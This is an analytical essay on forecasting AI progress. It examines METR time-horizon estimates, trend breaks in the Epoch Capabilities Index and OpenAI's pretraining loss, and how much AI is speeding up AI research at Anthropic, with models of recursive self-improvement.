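Every curve so far depends on the measured horizons being fairly reliable, but the recent ones are very uncertain. METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5 estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. In that January 2026 note, a METR researcher said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For Opus 4.6 the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about two years of progress at METR's original pace. Both slowing and accelerating curves can pass through that range.

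The intervals are wide because the tests were nearly too easy for the best models. In April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's famous chart might soon be obsolete. No task was longer than 30 hours, and there were so few long ones that a handful could change a result a lot. When METR left out the tasks that are publicly available online, its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these problems, and METR thought the scores were legitimate.

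METR also corrected an error in its own formula, which until March 2026 included a penalty that made each model's success curve too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on early ones. Errors in task length also affect recent models most. The tasks with the longest recorded times are often ones whose length was overestimated, and only the strongest models' scores depend on them. METR's rough correction for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made little difference to models released before Opus 4.5.

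Corrections like these can bend a curve by lowering its recent end and leaving the rest in place. Kwa and colleagues found the opposite effect in 2025, when they calculated horizons from a set of real programming problems. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. They traced the difference to the time estimates for easy problems. Of four problems that annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes, three took METR's testers 26, 67 and 84 minutes. These underestimates made weak models look weaker than they were, so progress looked too fast.

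None of these errors is large enough to hide the growth, and the long-run rate is much better established than the shape of the curve over the last year. At recent rates, cutting the latest horizon by a third sets the record back by two or three months. When METR replaced part of its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with both the old suite and the new one, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

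Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the trend depends on how tidy the tasks are. They scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks, but among tasks lasting under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both the tidier half and the messier half. But no task scored above 8, and writing a good research paper would score 9 to 15. Naam, whose figures from inside OpenAI show slower growth, is disputing the trend on work that messy, and METR's tasks can't settle that dispute.

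### The forecasts in November 2026

New data test the curves better than any score on old data. Ge and colleagues' S-curve makes a firm prediction because an S-curve reaches exactly half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, according to *The Autonomous Frontier*. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection, when the curve was already past halfway. Given its total error, the curve can miss GPT-5 by at most 20 minutes, so its ceiling can't be higher than about five and a quarter hours and is probably nearer four.

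The ceiling was already doubtful before the paper appeared. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was above four hours, though its interval was wide enough to allow for a plateau. Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper and scored about 12 hours. Even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was just above the highest ceiling estimate.

The two-part model allows more growth. It agrees with METR's exponential until early July 2026. A horizon that doubled every seven months from one hour in March 2025 would be about 5 hours by then. Reasoning was at roughly half its final level at that point, and base capability was past half of its own. Each could at most double, so the horizon could at most quadruple, to about 20 hours. The model's November forecast would be well below that.

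The table compares the forecasts with what Kinniment and colleagues measured. The middle rows extend METR's figure for Opus 4.5 by twelve months.

| Forecast | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Under 5.25 hours |
| Straight line in hours, at the pace of March to November 2025 | 10 hours |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | Under 20 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 16 hours |
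| Doubling every 4.3 months | 33 hours |
| Straight path in the Bayesian reanalysis | About 21 hours |
| Hyperbola with q = 1, 2 or 3 | Infinite |
| **Measured** | **Up to 27 hours** |

The S-curves and the straight line gave forecasts that were too low, and the hyperbolas predicted an infinite horizon by dates that have passed without one. The forecasts from the two doubling times fall on either side of the measured figure, and neither is far off given the uncertainty in the starting value for Opus 4.5. So even after a year of rapid progress, this simple test doesn't clearly distinguish a doubling time of seven months from one of 4.3 months. METR also switched to harder tasks, which makes the comparison less certain.

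Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, abandoned her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 after the result for Opus 4.6. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she now expected more than 100 hours. Although she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, she was persuaded by the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

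The new guess was almost four times too high compared with November's 27 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would take about seven more months to reach 100 hours. This doesn't quite prove that she overreacted, because her guess was for tasks like those in the old suite, and she had doubted that METR could write enough long ones to measure the horizon. Still, one new model led a well-informed person to change her forecast by a factor of four in seven weeks.

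### When a ceiling would become visible

The failure of the June 2025 S-curve doesn't rule out a later one. On an S-curve with ceiling K, the growth rate at horizon h is

growth rate = k · (1 − h/K)

where k is the rate at the start. When the horizon is at 1% of its ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than exponential. At 20% of the ceiling, a doubling time that began at 3.6 months has stretched to 4.5 months. That change is smaller than the reanalysis's uncertainty about the doubling time, which ran from 3.7 to 5.1 months.

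A ceiling at five times the current horizon could therefore go unnoticed. With the best models at 27 hours, that ceiling would be about 135 hours, less than a working month. On such a curve, the horizon would reach the inflection point in about seven months and 90% of the ceiling in about a year and a half. The horizon data can't rule out that AI will stall below a working month, but they don't give any reason to expect it either.

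Growth could also speed up without warning. Cotra pointed out that people divide very long projects into shorter pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of them might split up projects of any size, and the horizon would suddenly become very long. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they're working on, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Results on shorter tasks can't show whether she is right.

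The data rule out growth by a fixed number of hours per year since 2019, which would have put GPT-4 at 46 minutes instead of 9 and the best models of late 2026 at under two hours. They don't show whether growth will continue at the same doubling time, speed up or stop. Forecasters need other evidence, such as the limits on money and chips, to support either decades of slow progress or a continuation of the curve to advanced AI.

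## When the trend changes

A forecast of steady progress over decades assumes the pace will hold. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the pace has already changed once since 2021. Two straight lines that meet in 2024 fit the best scores better than one line does, and the second is about twice as steep.

### The break of 2024

Epoch AI looked for the break in the scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. For each of 5,000 possible dates, the analysts drew two lines that met on that date. The pair that best fit the record scores met on April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

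Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one because they have more parameters. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raised this objection to a similar bend in METR's time horizons. Epoch AI accounted for this by comparing the fits on two standard scores that penalize extra parameters. One favored the break by a factor of 13.5 and the other by 5.7. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamplings of the records, the break fit better in 80 to 90% of them, even after the penalty. This is fairly good evidence that the pace changed, but the size of the speed-up is quite uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

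In a later analysis, Epoch AI sorted models by type instead of by date. Records set by reasoning models rose 14 points a year between September 2024 and June 2026, while records set by other models rose 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Extending the slower trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, a score the slower trend would not reach until 2029.

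In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight growth curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity. The analysts fitted each curve to the early part of the record and checked how well it predicted the following six months. They used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from the coding test WeirdML. On the first three measures combined, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the analysts could conclude that progress had sped up, but not exactly how fast it was growing.

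### What reasoning models changed

Developers turn a base model into a reasoning model by giving it problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model writes out many attempts at each problem, and further training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The finished model also writes out its reasoning when people use it, so it can use far more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. OpenAI released the first two such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024.

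This method can produce a jump because developers can apply it to a model they already have. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its earlier V3. In Epoch AI's data, V3 scored 133 in December 2024 and R1 scored almost 140 a month later, a gain equal to about a year of progress at the slower rate. The method can also make the trend steeper. Companies spent little on this kind of training at first, so they could increase that spending several times over without waiting for bigger data centers.

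The dates match less well. The best estimate of the break is five months before o1-preview came out, and even the 90% interval ends in August 2024, a few weeks before the release. Some of the mismatch comes from the method, which fits two lines that have to meet. These can't represent a jump, so a sudden rise in September pulls the estimated break earlier.

But models without reasoning training also sped up in 2024. Their highest score was 126.2 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and still only 126.5 the following February. A year later, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. Another commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* offers a possible reason. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was so good at software engineering that people suspected the company had used reinforcement learning on coding problems, before anyone sold a reasoning model. The slow trend before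 the break also averages a jump and a pause. GPT-4 scored about 7 points more than GPT-3.5, released a year earlier, and no other company's model matched it until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024.

### Whether the tests bent the line

A rival explanation is that the tests changed while the pace of progress stayed the same. Benchmarks designed around current models may separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply than older tests did. If the index doesn't fully correct for this, it will exaggerate recent gains.

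In the formula behind ECI, a benchmark's slope, α, determines how many index points a rise in score represents. A rise from 27% to 73% represents 25 points if the slope is 0.08, but 12.5 if it is 0.16. Epoch AI estimates every slope from the data. If it estimated the slopes of the newer tests at half their true size, progress on them would look twice as fast, which would be enough to create the whole break. The speed-up among ordinary models fits this explanation, because a stretched scale would affect every kind of model.

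WeirdML is some evidence for it too. All models take the same test, and Epoch AI found that a single straight line described their progress best. Epoch AI also suggested other possible reasons for the straight line. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't targeted in their recent training. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to reveal a break reliably. Even if those reasons are right, other abilities may have kept to the old pace, because the three measures that sped up lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

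METR's time horizon is the best evidence against the rival explanation that new benchmarks caused the speedup, because METR gives old and new models largely the same tasks and rates their difficulty by how long humans take to do them. Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon also sped up, in October 2024, though by only 40%.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to think this figure is too low. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for models, while outside that range difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.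 Models crossed this range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and October 2024, when an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes. If we measured progress by difficulty, progress before the break would look slower and the speed-up afterwards larger.

Some of the break is therefore probably real. The jump from V3 to R1 is hard to explain by changes in the tests, because the two models came out a month apart. How much of the rest is real is still an open question, but researchers could investigate it fairly easily by recalculating ECI using only benchmarks published before 2024. If the bend disappeared, the newer tests would be the likely cause. Many of the older benchmarks are now too easy to separate the best models, so a better experiment would give every available model since GPT-4 the same new set of tests, with a very wide range of difficulty. The set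 would have to include work that programs can't score, because the faster pace is most in doubt there.

### The horizon trend in late 2026

Several forecasters expected the faster pace to be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* proposed that reinforcement learning was quickly catching up with pretraining in scale. Once it caught up, growth would return to the old rate, and the faster period would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for much the same reason.

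METR's update of November 20, 2026 added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same as *METR Time Horizons* had calculated in January for the period since 2024. So the slowdown had not arrived by November, and the horizon trend had not accelerated again either.

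The gain since the break is also larger than a one-time shift of less than a year's progress would produce. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from one hour in March 2025, it would have reached about 7 hours in November 2026. It was actually 27 hours, which is almost two doublings more, or 13 months of progress at the old pace. The new tasks make this comparison rough. A slowdown in 2027 would still fit the forecast in *METR Time Horizons*.

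Kinniment and colleagues ran robustness checks on their results, and nine days later ErnestScribbler (2026) published an independent check of METR's horizons, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR treats the time a task takes people as exactly known, although few people have attempted most of the long tasks and nobody has completed some of them. ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in these times in the final estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

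A possible bias in the measurements could also change the estimated pace. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, they finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easy ones would have. METR would then have underestimated the time horizons of recent models, and the true trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

A second break may have followed at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate doesn't show how much of the speedup is due to AI doing research. The size of the break again depends on whether the analyst allows for a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's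 chart with a jump at Anthropic's Mythos models and found that the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. The user also excluded the smaller Sonnet models, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

The public index shows no second break up to summer 2026. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored within a point of Epoch AI's straight line. By mid-August, no model had beaten that score and the line was two points above it, a gap still well within the expected scatter. But the public index can't include the unreleased models behind much of METR's estimate.

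### Pretraining loss

The sharpest change in trend in any AI record is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, so GPT-4's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A 2026 model reached about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens.

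Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the models' pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the record as confirmation from inside a leading company that bigger and better pretraining still brings gains.

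The factor of seven is large mainly because the starting rate was so small, so it should be interpreted with care. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by about 0.08 over the whole slow period. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounts for a drop of that size, and, as Mowshowitz noted, GPT-5.2 was hardly better almost three years later. The record therefore contains two breaks, a slowdown in 2023 and a speedup in 2026. Between them, loss stalled while ECI rose faster, because the gains came from later stages of training.

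The shape of the curve could also be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about this. Mowshowitz himself thinks it unlikely but possible, and adds that OpenAI admits the test text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, when it released GPT-4o in 2024. If the new tokenizer put 10% more code into each token, an equally good model would have a loss of 1.00 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, this would hide real progress between 2023 and 2025 and make the later speed-up look too large. It couldn't produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

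Reporting loss per byte of text instead of per token would remove this problem. Other companies' records would also help, because if several companies' curves bend at the same time, a common cause such as better algorithms is more likely than a change at OpenAI alone. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own curve, which also shows loss falling over time.

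In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes such a change, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got the delayed gains all at once. The bend in the trend coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming together. OpenAI gives a compatible account, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation.

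A forecast depends heavily on the choice between these readings. OpenAI expects important new abilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. The table shows how long log-perplexity would take to fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of that range.

| Assumption | Fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of 2022 to 2025 returns | 0.022 | 3 years |
| 2026 was a catch-up, so the average since GPT-4 applies | 0.043 | 20 months |
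| The pace of 2026 continues | 0.156 | 5 months |

The catch-up reading seems the most plausible of the three as a guide to the next few years. It explains both the stall and the sudden fall, and it doesn't require a permanent sevenfold change, for which there is less than a year of data. It would be wrong if loss kept falling at the 2026 rate well into 2027, after the delayed gains had run out.

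Even a lasting break in loss wouldn't translate directly into capability. Some uncertainty about the next token will always remain, and nobody knows how much. Under the scaling law given earlier, with both exponents at 0.3, the improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to using about 7 times as much computing power if the lowest possible loss is 0.3, and about 80 times as much if it is 0.6. Loss also doesn't measure what developers add after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their ECI still rose over time, at about 52% of the rate for the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35 to 75%).

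### Forecasting with breaks

A forecaster can allow for breaks without knowing when they will come. If they arrive at random, once every τ years on average, then

chance of no break in t years = e^(−t/τ)

If the trend breaks once every 10 years on average, the chance of no break in 20 years is e^(−2), or about 14%. If it breaks once every 5 years on average, the chance is e^(−4), or about 2%.

| Average gap between breaks | No break in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 30 years |
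|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 37% | 14% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 years | 61% | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 20 years | 78% | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| 100 years | 95% | 90% | 82% | 74% |

The difficulty is choosing τ, because the AI record alone barely constrains it. ECI has had one clear break in about five years. If breaks are random, that is consistent with an average gap of anywhere from one year to 200 (a 95% interval).

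Breaks are rarer in longer historical records. In a 2020 study of discontinuous progress, AI Impacts examined nearly forty past technological trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. It found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph message, that each clearly advanced a measure by more than a century of progress at its previous rate. Jumps that large came about once per thousand years in each trend. Just over half of the trends had a jump of some size. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because it suspected they contained a jump, so these rates are probably too high for technology in general.

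The AI Impacts study is an imperfect guide to AI timelines because it counted sudden jumps, and a change of slope matters more over decades. The jump that came with the first reasoning models equaled about nine months of progress at the earlier rate, much too small to count in the study. The steeper slope that followed has already added more than that. Philippon's productivity data are a closer comparison because they show changes of slope, with three breaks in roughly 350 years. But productivity averages over thousands of technologies, which smooths out most of their individual breaks. Trends in a young field that depends on a few companies and methods should break more often, and 5 to 20 years between breaks seems a reasonable guess for AI.

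A break in the trend can slow progress as well as speed it up. The loss of OpenAI's models stopped falling for almost three years after GPT-4, and growth in internet revenue slowed about tenfold after the dot-com boom. Suppose a milestone is 20 years away at the present pace, and a break comes after five years. The milestone would arrive 12.5 years from now if the break doubled the pace, or 35 years from now if it halved it.

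If we ignore any later breaks, the milestone has a 14% chance of arriving on schedule, a 43% chance of arriving early and a 43% chance of arriving late. The possibility of breaks therefore doesn't make the median date earlier, but it does mean that someone who plans on having 20 years has a 32% chance of getting 15 or less, and the same chance of getting more than 30.

Real breaks in the trend have causes, and forecasters can see some of them coming. Limits on money and chips would slow progress, while AI systems that do AI research could speed it up. It makes sense to estimate the chance and timing of these foreseeable breaks separately and to use the random rate only for surprises.

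A new break would also take time to notice. Epoch AI's trend line projects a record of 170 on January 1, 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. A typical new record would leave a band of that width about five months after the pace doubled, or about six months after it halved. Confirming the change would take longer, because one unusual model would be weak evidence. Epoch AI's estimate that the trend broke in April 2024 uses data up to December 2025, twenty months later.

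## When AI speeds up AI research

One foreseeable break in the trend would come from recursive self-improvement, in which better models speed up AI research and faster research produces better models sooner. In its extreme form, called an intelligence explosion, AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within a few years or less.

A straight-line forecast leaves the loop out. Including it means multiplying the constant yearly gain v by a second factor:

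yearly gain = v · s(C)

C is the present level of AI capability, and s(C) is the research speed-up that AI at that level provides. Capability growth accelerates only while s is rising. If s rises from 1 to 2 and stays there, capability still grows linearly, but at twice the original rate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by 14 points a year. Without feedback, a milestone 140 points away would take 10 years to reach. If the speed-up s is 1 today and doubles smoothly with every 28 points, the first 28 points would take 1.4 years instead of two. Each further 28 would take half as long as the 28 before, so the whole distance would take 2.8 years.

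| Research speed-up from AI | Time to gain 140 points |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1× | 10 years |
| Doubles with every 28 points, up to 2× | 5.4 years |
| Doubles with every 28 points, up to 4× | 3.7 years |
| Doubles with every 28 points, up to 10× | 2.9 years |
| Doubles with every 28 points, no ceiling | 2.8 years |

The speed-up must have some ceiling, because without one the formula gives infinite capability after 2.9 years. A ceiling of 10× barely changes the wait here, since most of the wait is spent on the early points, when the speed-up is still small. A ceiling of 2× nearly doubles the wait.

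### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the size of s is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key people. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

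In the main measurement, Anthropic's index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing this with the other evidence, most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

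Three of the unreleased models behind this estimate finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for the Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7×, and that METR attributes its own higher figure to the newer models.

METR had reason to expect a smaller number. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a large acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3× for this year. The result is therefore evidence against the models that predicted little feedback, even if the exact figure is doubtful.

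METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees said that AI mainly assists people and contributes little on its own, with some signs that this will soon change.

The estimate could be too high because the index favors tasks that a program can check, and because Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If its normal pace was 25% higher than the measured one, the speed-up falls from 1.9× to about 1.5×. METR notes that the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

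Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that the missing parts include estimates of acceleration in training, how much progress came from each of computing power, data and algorithms, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work.

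Anthropic's safety policy treats acceleration of this size as a warning sign. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who took no part in her employer's assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed so far.

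### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Employees' estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal polls, people using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and one person's productivity gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

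A simple formula from Greenblatt relates the two kinds of speed-up:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute (the computing power that runs experiments) stays fixed, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much labor, and 12 times the labor would make progress almost four times as fast. That is twice what METR measured.

Greenblatt had already doubted a smaller claim in April. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he used a strict definition of a fourfold gain, in which AI is as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. He thought this very unlikely. But his formula implies that a fourfold gain would make progress 2.1 times as fast, which is close to METR's figure from half a year later. He may have been right about April, with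 the gain reaching fourfold by October, or something else may have caused some of the acceleration.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. If half of a researcher's time went to other work, and every line of code required as much of that work as before, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase means that researchers found ways to use much more code for the same amount of other work. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion, and a commenter described a less impressive possibility, in which teams use the extra code to try more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

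Computing power for experiments may explain a large part of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for them, since their ideas need testing. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labor and research compute doubles the pace of progress, but labor accounts for only 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves AI with 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, and argues that the result doesn't depend on this formula. METR's finding about training compute doesn't count against his argument, because experiments are a separate use of chips.

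AI may still have caused the extra spending on experiments, which matters for assigning credit, but a forecaster needs to know whether the speed-up will last. A speed-up that depends on buying more chips every year will fade when the money or the chips run short, however useful the AI researchers are.

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind and David Holtz of OpenAI were among those who doubted METR's result. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by another OpenAI employee, the critics objected to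 a lack of rigor, due largely to the redactions, and observed that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

OpenAI, by contrast, credits automation with a smaller part of the recent fall in its pretraining loss. That doesn't directly contradict METR, which studied another company and a different measure. OpenAI also says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. It thinks a sudden run of pretraining discoveries by AI is conceivable as early as 2027, by analogy with mathematics, where its models began producing major results soon after an upgrade.

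The strength of the loop depends less than one might expect on AI's disputed share of the acceleration. On METR's figure, 80% of a twofold acceleration comes from AI, so s is about 1.8. On Tadepalli's, less than half does, so s is below 1.5. Suppose that s was close to 1 in October 2025 and rose to its present level while Anthropic made as much progress as would have taken two years at the old pace. Then s doubles with every 2.4 years' worth of progress on METR's figure and every 3.4 or more on Tadepalli's, compared with two in the worked example. Both rates would end linear growth within a few years if they continued, but one year at one company is very little evidence that they will.

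### What would keep the speed-up from rising

Scarce computing power is the most immediate obstacle. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) frames the issue as whether research labor and research compute can replace each other. The paper explains that if they are strong enough complements, the loop may fizzle even while AI supplies more and more labor. Greenblatt's formula has no ceiling, because more labor always helps. A stricter one does:

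progress = 2 / (1/labor + 1/compute)

Labor and compute both start at 1. With compute fixed, four times the labor makes progress 1.6 times as fast, 12 times the labor makes it 1.85 times as fast, and unlimited labor only doubles its speed.

Anthropic's numbers fit this formula well, with a reported 12× gain for individuals and a measured 1.9× gain for the company. If both figures are accurate and only AI labor changed, the loop can add little more. If employees exaggerate their gains, there could be plenty of room for further improvement. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in this conclusion, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

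Researchers can also get more from the chips they have. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a loop that runs on better software alone. The two main obstacles it identifies are that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once and that training each new generation of models can take months. Better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so an AI research team could shorten them as it went along. Forethought concludes that the obstacles would slow progress but not necessarily prevent an explosion.

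Each advance may also take more research than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density kept growing exponentially only because research effort grew so much. AI could supply that growth, but the feedback loop sustains itself only if discoveries increase research capacity faster than the effort needed for further discoveries rises.

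Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* separates this issue from the size of the initial speed-up. Suppose AI does all the research and doubling software quality doubles the research labor. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when total past research effort doubles.

| r | Each doubling of software quality takes | Capability on a logarithmic index |
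|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the one before | Rises ever more slowly |
| 1 | As long as the one before | Rises in a straight line |
| 2 | 0.7 times as long as the one before | Rises ever faster |

An intelligence explosion therefore requires r to be above 1. If r is 1 or lower, full automation could still cause a large jump in the pace of progress, followed by steady or slowing growth. In that case, a linear forecast would need a new slope but could remain linear.

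In September, Naam estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He cited diminishing returns to research and OpenAI's data, in which AI could complete only short research tasks. He also saw no sign yet that progress was speeding up. METR's report has since undercut that last point, at least for Anthropic, but a twofold speed-up is compatible with his estimate, which concerns whether the loop can sustain itself after the first gain.

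Measurements of r may be too high because some algorithms help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that improves efficiency by 1.1× in a small training run and 4× in one that uses 100,000 times as much computation. A company that keeps buying chips sees the larger gain and may credit it entirely to better research, but much of that gain would never appear if the stock of chips were fixed. Davidson thinks the distortion is small, because companies probably remeasure their algorithms every few months and little scaling happens in between. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

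*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, models feedback loops beyond software alone. In its model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output finances further research. Together, these two loops can offset diminishing returns that neither could offset alone. This makes explosive growth easier to reach than the software-only calculation implies, though building factories and power plants takes much longer than rewriting code.

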